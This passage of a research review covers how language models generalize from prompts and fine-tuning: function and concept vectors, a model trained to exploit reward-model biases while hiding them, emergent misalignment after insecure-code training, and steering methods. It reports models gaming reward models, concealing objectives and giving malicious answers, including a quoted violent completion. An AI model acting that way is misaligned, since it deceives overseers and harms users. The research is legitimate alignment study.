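Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions, with a *cosine similarity* close to 0 (1 means the same direction). Function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90 in Llama-3.1-70B, even across different relations. They therefore contain a lot of information about the format. They still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word, so the letter answers in multiple-choice questions don't fully explain the grouping. Concept vectors grouped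 mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format.

So researchers find different heads depending on what they select for. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses another criterion, ranking heads by how much their output on a task differs from their average output on ordinary text.

### The opposite of "salty"

To see what each vector does, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed two tasks. In each prompt, three examples gave the opposite of an English word and two translated an English word into French. When the prompt ended with "salty →", Llama-3.1-70B tended to translate, giving a 49 per cent probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2 per cent to "sweet".

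The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats. The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points.

| Where the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

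The function vector from English word pairs worked best of all. But the one from French pairs made the model start French words for "sweet", such as "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice questions mostly made it open a bracket, which is how answers began in those questions. The concept vectors pushed the model towards "sweet" in all three cases.

The function vector encodes the constraint that the answer must be an opposite and must come in a certain form. The concept vector is closer to encoding "opposite" alone, and the rest of the prompt determines the form. A further experiment supports this. When the mixed prompts were in Spanish, concept vectors from English examples made the model more likely to give the Spanish opposite, not the English one.

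The extra condition is sometimes less specific than it looks. Function vectors from Spanish word pairs pushed the models towards French translations almost as much as those from French pairs did. The vectors may therefore encode something like "answer in another language", with the prompt determining which language.

The general pattern seen with the single query "salty" also held on average over 100 prompts for each relation. Function vectors usually had larger effects when their format matched the prompt. Concept vectors had smaller effects but were more consistent across formats.

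### An abstract representation that can't start the task

Edits with concept vectors work only when the task is already in the prompt, even though these vectors leave out irrelevant details. The "salty" prompts contained both opposites and translations, and the concept vector strengthened one of the two tasks. It did very little when there were no examples to strengthen.

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study of Llama 3.1, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that, without examples, function vectors made the 8-billion-parameter model perform the task in about 50 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for concept vectors. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58 and 2 per cent. They also found that concept vectors could represent the right relation even when the model gave the wrong answer.

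Concept vectors have only a weak effect without examples, even though each one combines the outputs of the chosen heads. This is evidence that the search for causal heads didn't miss the concept heads just because it changed one head at a time. Such a search can miss heads that act together, as in the rhyme experiments on Gemma-3-27B, where no single head mattered but five together did. The researchers also patched heads' outputs from one format into another, in case patching within a format had favoured format-specific heads. This again picked out function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads.

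That last result also complicates the idea that function vectors are tied to their format. Patching the heads' outputs across formats clearly helped in some cases, which it shouldn't have if those outputs were completely unrelated. Later layers may have learned to respond in the same way to several different signals for "opposite". The general rule would then be partly in the weights that process those signals, as in the maze network, where the weights recognized any cheese and the activations held one location.

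It isn't clear how the two kinds of vector are related. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may recognize a task and function-vector heads carry it out. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs.

The most abstract representation of a task can differ from the one that drives the output. This is a problem for the first step of Wentworth's plan, which is to find the network's own concept for the desired target. Someone who looks for a representation that stays the same across languages and formats might find a very good match for "opposite", connect it to the rest of the network, and see almost no change in behaviour. Looking for whatever changes behaviour would instead find a vector that works, but that vector might also push the output towards French or add a stray bracket.

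A model can also do a task well when these methods detect no general concept for it. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that represented "next" and "previous" in the same way for familiar lists, such as weekdays, and for positions in an arbitrary row of symbols. No head scored above 0.16, while the best head for relations like "antonym" scored 0.75 on the same measure. Llama-3.1-70B still got 98 per cent of the familiar lists and 62 per cent of the arbitrary rows right.

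The model's accuracy at finding the next letter fell from 35 per cent with the normal alphabet to 5 per cent after five changes to its order and zero after ten. This suggests that the model relies on lists it has memorized. The function vector that took GPT-J from "Sunday" to "Monday" may therefore represent "next item in a list you know" rather than a general concept of "next". But the researchers searched only for linear representations, so they could have missed a general concept in some other form.

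### Why a task may not behave like a goal

Task vectors are among the clearest cases of retargeting, since one edit changes what a model does and leaves its vocabulary and knowledge available for the new task. But these tasks are mappings from inputs to outputs. The antonym vector, for example, makes the model answer "small" when given "big". An agent's goal has to keep guiding it as its situation changes, so the cup agent should go around a box that blocks its path. The task vector experiments didn't require the model to consider several plans, notice that one had failed and try another.

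Most of the tasks also need only a one-word answer. Hendel and colleagues chose them for that reason, and warn that more complex tasks may not fit into one vector. In Todd and colleagues' work, GPT-J sometimes went on to translate a whole sentence into French after translating the intended word, which hints that the task can persist beyond one word. But they added the vector again at every new token, so the model didn't have to retain the task by itself.

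A better test would give a language-model agent a few examples of completed errands, such as fetching different red cups, and extract a vector from its activations. The researchers could then inject the vector once, at the start of a new errand, and put obstacles in the agent's way. If the agent still fetched a red cup by a new route, the vector would have set something much closer to a goal. They could then use bowls and blue cups to test how general that goal was.

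## Fine-tuning: whether models learn the trained cases or a wider category

A few examples in a prompt can set a language model's task, but only for that prompt. Fine-tuning uses many more examples and changes the weights, so the effect lasts. Either way, the examples don't determine how widely the model will apply what it learns. Suppose developers train a model to put chocolate in every recipe and to end every political answer with advice to vote. The model might learn two separate behaviours, or something that covers both, such as doing whatever scores well in training. Researchers can test this by leaving some cases out of training and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in those cases too.

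### Five biases left out of training

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment of this kind on a version of Claude Haiku. Developers often train an assistant with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. A reward model can be biased, giving answers high scores for something people don't want. The researchers trained Claude on documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 such biases. They then trained it to act on most of them and penalized it for mentioning them.

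Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment with an open model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Like Marks and colleagues, they left five biases out of the second stage, which covered 46 others. (The remaining one seems to be a bias against answers that admit flaws in the training, which had a stage of its own.)

One of the biases left out of training was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude added such verses more often as it learned to act on the other biases, and by the end it did so about 85 per cent of the time.

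Separate habits for the trained biases would not have this effect. But the documents described all the biases, so the model could have learned to act on every bias in the Oxford study's fixed list rather than to please reward models in general. Testing a bias from outside the list can distinguish these possibilities. In a test that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, the model reads several news articles, one of which mentions that a reward model prefers something, such as bullet points. In the comparison version, the preference belongs to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the Haiku model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. So at least part of its target was a constraint, "whatever a reward model is said to prefer", which also covered preferences from outside the training data.

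### One feature for the whole list

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this target in the model's activations. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on pretraining text, including the documents about the study, but not on any conversations. One feature responded almost exclusively to passages about the study or its biases.

They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, laid out as conversations between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100. Without that layout, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five more bias features were each active in between 19 and 100 per cent of the conversations, but in at most 3 per cent of the same texts without the layout.

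The model therefore represents the general category whenever it acts as an assistant, even if no particular bias applies. Other features determine which bias it acts on. When a user asks for a poem, for example, the bias features and some poetry features jointly activate features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features had these effects:

| What the model adds | Did it train on this bias? | Normally | With bias features suppressed |
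|---|---|---|---|
| A verse about the poem | no | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advice to call 911, after a question about law schools | no | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote, after the same question | yes | 56% | 0% |
| "Chocolate" as the best ingredient for soup | yes | yes | "vegetables" instead |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the model uses a representation of the category, because the model was not trained on either behaviour.

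The chocolate answer had a second cause. Features for herbs and other ingredients raised the probability of "chocolate" directly, and more strongly than the bias features did. So training on chocolate had reinforced the general target and also created a tendency that applied only to recipes. We can't tell from a trained case which of the two is responsible for a model's behaviour, since both lead to the same answer.

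### When the training method changes the result

Sheshadri and colleagues compared two ways of training Llama 3.3 70B on the same material. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate good answers, here ones that exploited many biases. In *direct preference optimization*, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Both methods made the model exploit the trained biases more. Preference optimization also made it exploit the biases left out of this training more, but supervised fine-tuning made it exploit them less than it had before this stage.

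This may have been an accident of how the data was filtered. The filter was meant to remove every example in which one of the five left-out biases could apply. If it missed some examples whose answers didn't use the bias, a model that imitates those answers learns to avoid it. Preference optimization wouldn't teach this, because neither answer in the pair would use the bias. If this explanation is right, a few leftover examples can make a model look as if it has learned only the cases it was trained on.

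The evidence for a general target is weaker in Llama than in Claude. In the test with news articles, Llama favoured the reward model's preferences only slightly more than people's, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active when the model showed three of the biases: quoting a country's population, adding needless decimals and recommending films. It also responded to the documents about the study. But in the original Llama it responded to chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues report no test of whether suppressing it changes the model's behaviour.

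*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning on such biases also leaves traces of particular ones. The method compares the scores a model gives to possible next words in ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning. In models with hidden biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. These traces might come from the descriptions the model was trained on rather than from what it learned to do, so they don't rule out a general target.

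### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can also learn a category that nobody intended. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the request hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers named *emergent misalignment*.

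The best-known figure for how often this happens, about 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance. Their paper, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and some open models. For example, versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 were asked to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship". The version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

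*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes two controls that Betley and colleagues ran. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the request gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching. The second control is more informative about what the models learned, because its models also learned to write insecure code, so the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment. The difference is what the answer implies about its writer, since only a careless or malicious programmer would hand over flawed code without a warning.

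### A type of character as the category

One explanation is that the model already represents various characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever of them would give the training answers. A small calculation shows how this would work. Suppose the model mixes an honest character with a malicious one, whose share of the mixture is $w$. If they give a certain training answer with probabilities $q_h$ and $q_m$, and we update the mixture by Bayes' rule, the malicious character's new share is

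$$w' = \frac{w\,q_m}{w\,q_m + (1-w)\,q_h}.$$

Suppose the malicious character starts with a share of 1 per cent. If it inserts a flaw half the time and the honest one does so 1 per cent of the time, its share rises to 34 per cent after one insecure answer and 96 per cent after two. But if the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, both characters are equally likely to provide it, and the share stays at 1 per cent. Fine-tuning doesn't literally follow Bayes' rule, but it also shifts the model towards whatever makes the training answers more likely.

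Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for such characters in GPT-4o. They first showed that training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Their datasets of bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects all caused it, whereas the matching sets of good advice didn't. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, had the same effect. The model received only a score for each answer rather than an answer to imitate, so the training carried much less information about how a malicious character would write. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

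They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from pretraining text, to find which features had become more active after the bad training. The feature that most strongly influenced misalignment normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering confirmed that it can both cause and suppress misaligned answers. Its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, but this is weaker evidence because they had selected the feature partly by how much it increased in many of the same models.

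The category isn't simply "evil character", however. Most of the other influential features related to sarcasm and fiction, and different datasets activated different combinations:

- Models trained on obviously bad advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd answers.
- Models trained on subtly bad advice had more activity in a feature for understatement, and were less likely to recommend crimes.
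- Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and less likely to give harmful advice.

No model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the effect of any single feature, so each dataset seems to strengthen a mixture of overlapping categories.

Greater activity in the toxic persona feature also isn't enough to make a model misaligned. When only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, but the models scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once at least 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

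### Lost safety training as a rival explanation

Fine-tuning might instead weaken the model's safety training, without strengthening any character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes this view. Schreiber and Goldstein have some evidence for it, since alignment fell more in models that started out better aligned ($r = -0.60$). They note, however, that these models might just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

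The control with a legitimate reason counts against this explanation, because training on insecure code should weaken safety about as much whether or not the user asked for insecure code. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

If a misaligned model had merely lost its safety training, it should also resemble its pretrained version. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned and pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 family. On the larger sets of questions, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. Losing safety training may therefore contribute, but it leaves most of the pattern unexplained.

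The characters might come from stories about hostile AI in the pretraining text. If so, changing how that text portrays AI should help. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained four models on different selections of such text, including one with extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. This suggests that the characters needn't be AIs, and morally questionable people in fiction may be enough.

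### Learning the task first

If training teaches the task by strengthening a malicious character, the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment should grow together. In the calculation above, the model can become more likely to write insecure code only by becoming more malicious. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by saving copies of their models throughout training. In the seven runs on insecure code that led to misalignment, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the task before their misalignment became statistically detectable. These models seem to have learned to write insecure code first and become broadly misaligned only later.

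Their tests measured only behaviour, however, and Wang and colleagues' feature became more active before any misaligned answers appeared. The broader representation may therefore have been growing from early on without affecting the answers enough to detect. Other behaviour changed sooner. In one run, the model's accuracy on a truthfulness test fell as it got better at writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the model had learned something like "be deceptive", with insecure code as a special case.

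Training on bad medical advice misaligned models faster than training on code. All 12 models became misaligned, on average 39 per cent of the way through training, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that medical advice about patient safety is much closer in meaning than code to their test prompts, which are about harm. Some of what they measured may therefore be the trained behaviour itself rather than a wider category.

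The type of training data also helps explain why studies disagree about how large a model must be to show broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code produced consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It also reports the effect when training could make only a rank-one change to a weight matrix. Those experiments used new datasets designed to produce more coherent misaligned answers. Small models can evidently learn broad misalignment, but insecure code seems to be a weak way to teach it.

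### Effects of length and wording

Several results from 2026 show that measurements of emergent misalignment depend on details that have little to do with alignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again, and it stayed well behaved even after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid and lasting recovery largely disappeared.

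This casts some doubt on an earlier result. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o, and that good health advice worked almost as well. They also found that the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This could mean that broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are separate, and that health advice removes only the misalignment. The comparison is worth repeating with answers of equal length.

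Rao and colleagues didn't find a stable internal sign of misalignment either. Earlier work had reported a sudden change of direction in the weights when misalignment begins. Rao's team saw such a change only in the first round of training, and it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. This is a problem for claims about a sharp transition, but not for the toxic persona feature, which is in the activations rather than the weights and wasn't examined in their study.

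The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions, many of which are very short, such as "hey I feel bored". *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a study of two Qwen2.5 models, found that longer prompts changed the rate substantially. Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment, and the study traces much of this disagreement to the length of the test prompts. No single property of the harmless data explained the rest, but the position of the harmless examples in the model's activations predicted whether they would help.

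Harmless data can also have side effects. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing in ordinary examples of good behaviour tended to make models less coherent. Zhang and colleagues found that training on a website's most upvoted chemistry answers made models somewhat misaligned, though training on the most downvoted answers made them more so. Researchers who train only on bad answers may therefore blame the answers' badness for effects that any unfamiliar training data would have caused.

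These problems make absolute rates and claims about how quickly a model recovers unreliable. They matter less for Betley and colleagues' comparison of insecure code with and without a legitimate reason. Both groups of models answered the same test questions and were trained on the same kind of answers, so length is unlikely to explain the difference. We can therefore be fairly confident that models learn something broader than the trained task in some settings. The claim that they learn a type of character depends much more on the feature studies, the most detailed of which covers only one model, GPT-4o.

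### Which questions change most

Emergent misalignment affects some questions more than others. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions. They could predict 20 to 50 per cent of this variation from the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning has more effect on questions that the model already represents similarly to the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each test question's activations lay along the main directions in which the training prompts varied. In the middle layer, this overlap explained about 84 per cent of the variation in how closely the shift in a question's activations matched the shift for the training prompts, compared with about 3 per cent for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26 per cent. These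 results concern shifts in activations rather than misaligned answers.

The pattern Zhang and colleagues found resembles that of the maze agents trained on coloured shapes, where learning to value one object raised the value of others according to how similar they were. A category with sharp boundaries would instead affect all its members equally. The model may still have a wide category such as "malicious character", but how strongly it applies depends partly on the question.

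### Goblins and playful assistants

Sometimes a model learns a behaviour for only one context. OpenAI once rewarded a model for metaphors about creatures when its instructions told it to be nerdy, and it went on to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when this happens. They fine-tuned 120 models under 15 different *system prompts*, which are general instructions that come before the user's message. The models learned one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or praising the user. The researchers defined the narrowness of each result as

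$$\Delta = B_{train} - \bar{B}_{other},$$

where $B_{train}$ is how often the model shows the behaviour under the system prompt it trained with, and $\bar{B}_{other}$ is the average under other prompts.

A behaviour learned under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Behaviours generally spread less when the training prompt's activations were further from the model's activations with no system prompt. The correlation between this distance and how narrow the learned behaviour remained was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

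To test whether distance is a cause, Zhao and colleagues took a model told to be playful and used unrelated web text to train it to answer as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it the new behaviours. With this extra step, narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery. Training the playful model to imitate another role instead reduced narrowness by less in every case.

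Patching in the original model's activations at the system prompt reduced behaviours that had stayed narrow. For behaviours that had spread, patching worked better at the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation. Similarly, the hidden-objective model's bias features were active whenever the text was laid out as a conversation. In both cases, the behaviour spread because the model had linked it to being the assistant rather than to a particular role or topic.

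### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how traits spread from one subject to another. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. If $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the rates of unsafe answers on the trained and untrained subjects, their results roughly follow

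$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{out}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{in}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. For each pair of subjects, all five models lay close to the same line, even when their learning rates and training lengths differed. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were only moderately accurate for unsafe advice, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67, so the line isn't universal.

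If a model learned only to be unsafe in general, the two rates would be equal, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. The rates were nearly equal when the researchers trained models to flatter users. Models that learned to flatter people who asked about law did so almost as often on finance, security and sport. Unsafe advice usually spread less, and how far it spread varied by subject. So the same kind of training can teach one trait as a broad category and another in a form closer to the trained cases.

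The line also means that shorter training reduces the spread mainly because the model learns less of the trained behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein reached a more hopeful conclusion from their results for insecure code, but their results for medical advice agree with the finding here.

The slope for unsafe advice did depend on which layers the researchers trained. In all ten pairs of subjects, the trait spread less when they updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three. For the pair of medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. The examples were the same in both cases, so the examples alone can't determine how general the learned behaviour is.

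The layers where a trait's representation is strongest, judged by how easily steering evokes the trait, are not the ones where training spreads it furthest. When researchers steered a Qwen2.5 model towards unsafe answers, they got the most from steering the middle layers, but the spread between subjects showed no consistent trend with depth.

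## How precisely an objective can be edited

Developers who find that a model has learned the wrong thing will want to change that and leave everything else alone. To see how well an edit does this, we need three measurements:

- *Effect*: does the intended behaviour change in the cases the editor worked on?
- *Carry-over*: does the change hold in new wordings and settings?
- *Spillover*: how much else changes that the editor meant to leave alone?

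Suppose the cup agent now fetches cups of every kind, and its owner wants it to stop bringing cracked ones. The owner has one cracked cup to work with. One possible edit makes the agent ignore that cup, another adds the condition "not cracked", and a third removes its interest in cups. With ten trials per measurement, the invented results might look like this:

| Edit | Effect: leaves the cracked cup | Carry-over: leaves other cracked cups in new rooms | Spillover: stops fetching sound cups |
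|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore this cup (instance) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Add "not cracked" (constraint) | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ignore cups (category) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The constraint edit does best overall, although it misses some cracks and occasionally mistakes a painted line for a crack. It does best only because the owner's wish matches a condition that the agent can recognize. If the owner had wanted no cups at all, the category edit would have been exactly right. Someone who measured only the effect could barely tell the three edits apart.

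### Steering that works on average

Most tests of precision use steering. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions in which one answer, $y_+$, shows a certain trait and the other, $y_-$, doesn't. They recorded the model's activations $a$ at each answer to each question $x$, and averaged the difference over the dataset $D$:

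$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-) \in D} \big[a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)\big].$$

They then added multiples of $v$ to the activations and measured how much this raised the model's score for $y_+$ relative to $y_-$. They did this for 40 datasets in two chat models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this, because a vector that raises the score by 3 points on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 point on the rest still has an average gain of 1 point.

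Irrelevant details explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether the answer showing the trait was labelled A or B, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. The vectors mostly carried over to prompts with added instructions, though less well. They carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

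Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works better when the activation differences for individual examples point in similar directions. When they don't, their average may not correspond to anything the model represents. The model may not represent a trait as a single category even if English has a single name for it.

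### Broad intentions and exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how specific steering can be, using targets at three levels. For enthusiasm, the broadest target was to sound enthusiastic, the next was to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific was to use the word "hooray". These levels run roughly from a category to an instance.

A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it expressed the target, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The table gives a combined score for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over targets for personality, sentiment and language.

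| Method | Broad intention | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Average-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For broad intentions, the average-difference vector did as well as an instruction. For exact wording, it did almost nothing.

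In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with constraints on an answer's form. They extracted vectors by comparing prompts with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", then steered three models on new questions without the instruction. Averaged over five constraints, the best steering method for each model succeeded in 28 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with 90 to 96 per cent for the written instruction. Steering worked better for lowercase text, but no steering method ever got a model to end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!"

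One likely reason is that a fixed vector pushes in the same direction throughout the answer. This suits a constraint like lowercase text, which applies to every word, but a closing sentence has to appear once, in the right order and at the right moment. Researchers can edit an instance target, as Claude's rhymes show, but they need to know where and when the model represents it.

### What stronger steering costs

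Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and combined the scores as

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

with $O = 0$ if any of the three is zero. An answer that is all about the bridge but ignores the user's question therefore scores nothing.

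Prompting averaged 0.89. The best steering method, which was trained jointly to detect and produce each concept, averaged 0.54. Average-difference vectors scored 0.24 and sparse autoencoder features 0.17. With every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse autoencoder features perform nearly as well as one of the fine-tuning methods in AxBench if researchers select and label the features more carefully. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench's score. One of them, A-PSR, learns how strongly to apply its vector at each token.

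AxBench measures spillover only on relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures, including mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. No steering method expressed concepts more strongly than their main prompting method without causing more damage on average.

They also extracted vectors from English text and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows three of the methods on Gemma-2-2B. Changes are in points on AxBench's scales, which run from 0 to 2.

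| Method | Gain in concept score, English | Gain in concept score, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The average-difference vector had the same effect in the new languages as in English, but its spillover more than doubled. Testing only whether the effect carried over would not have revealed this increase, so spillover has to be measured again in each new setting.

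An edit can also harm the ability it was supposed to preserve. Cai and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B reason more briefly without making more mistakes. The vector that shortened its reasoning most, by 23 per cent, also lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 51 to 34 per cent. Instructing the model to be brief shortened its reasoning by 30 per cent and lowered accuracy only to 47 per cent.

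### Persona vectors

A personality trait is a broad category, so the results above suggest that steering should suit it fairly well. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) automates the search for directions that correspond to traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a written description of a trait. It then computes the difference between the model's average activations on answers with and without the trait, and keeps the vector from the layer where steering works best. Adding this vector brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses it.

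These vectors seem to capture something that persists through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from an 8-billion-parameter model early in pretraining, and they could still steer the finished assistant.

Subtracting a persona vector after training can reduce a model's general ability. Chen and colleagues found that *adding* a trait's vector during fine-tuning was a better way to prevent the trait, because the model then doesn't have to learn it to fit the data. Suppose bad training data would move the model 5 units along the "evil" direction. If developers add those 5 units during training, the data no longer push the model in that direction, and it returns to 0 when they stop. If they subtract 3 units instead, the model may learn 8 to compensate, and all 8 remain when the subtraction stops.

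Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, observed the harmful version of this when they trained Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misalignment direction. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter one. Steering in random directions did not raise the rate.

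*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some traits resist the standard method altogether, and that two traits that can be steered separately can interfere when both vectors are applied together. It concludes that persona vectors shouldn't be treated as independent sliders.

### A direction shared by misaligned models

If different kinds of bad training data all strengthened one representation of misalignment, a single edit could repair every model. Soligo and colleagues reported something close to this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They extracted a direction from each of several models misaligned by different datasets, again as a difference between average activations. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and removing the direction from one model also reduced misalignment in the others. However, Drake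 and Eberstadt note that these transfers all involved versions of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of datasets. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Format was part of the reason, because when they rewrote the medical advice as code, the original and rewritten versions gave directions with a similarity of only 0.46 in a Qwen model. The direction therefore seems to contain information about format as well as misalignment, much as function vectors do.

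This makes a big difference when someone uses the direction to edit a model. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 per cent. It isn't clear why. A useful control would be to remove a random direction and see whether that also raises the rate.

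Researchers may find a more general representation if they look for more than one direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a Qwen2.5 model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations between the two readings overlapped across four subjects, including code, far more than chance would predict. Nadaf measured this before any harmful fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning can't have created the representation.

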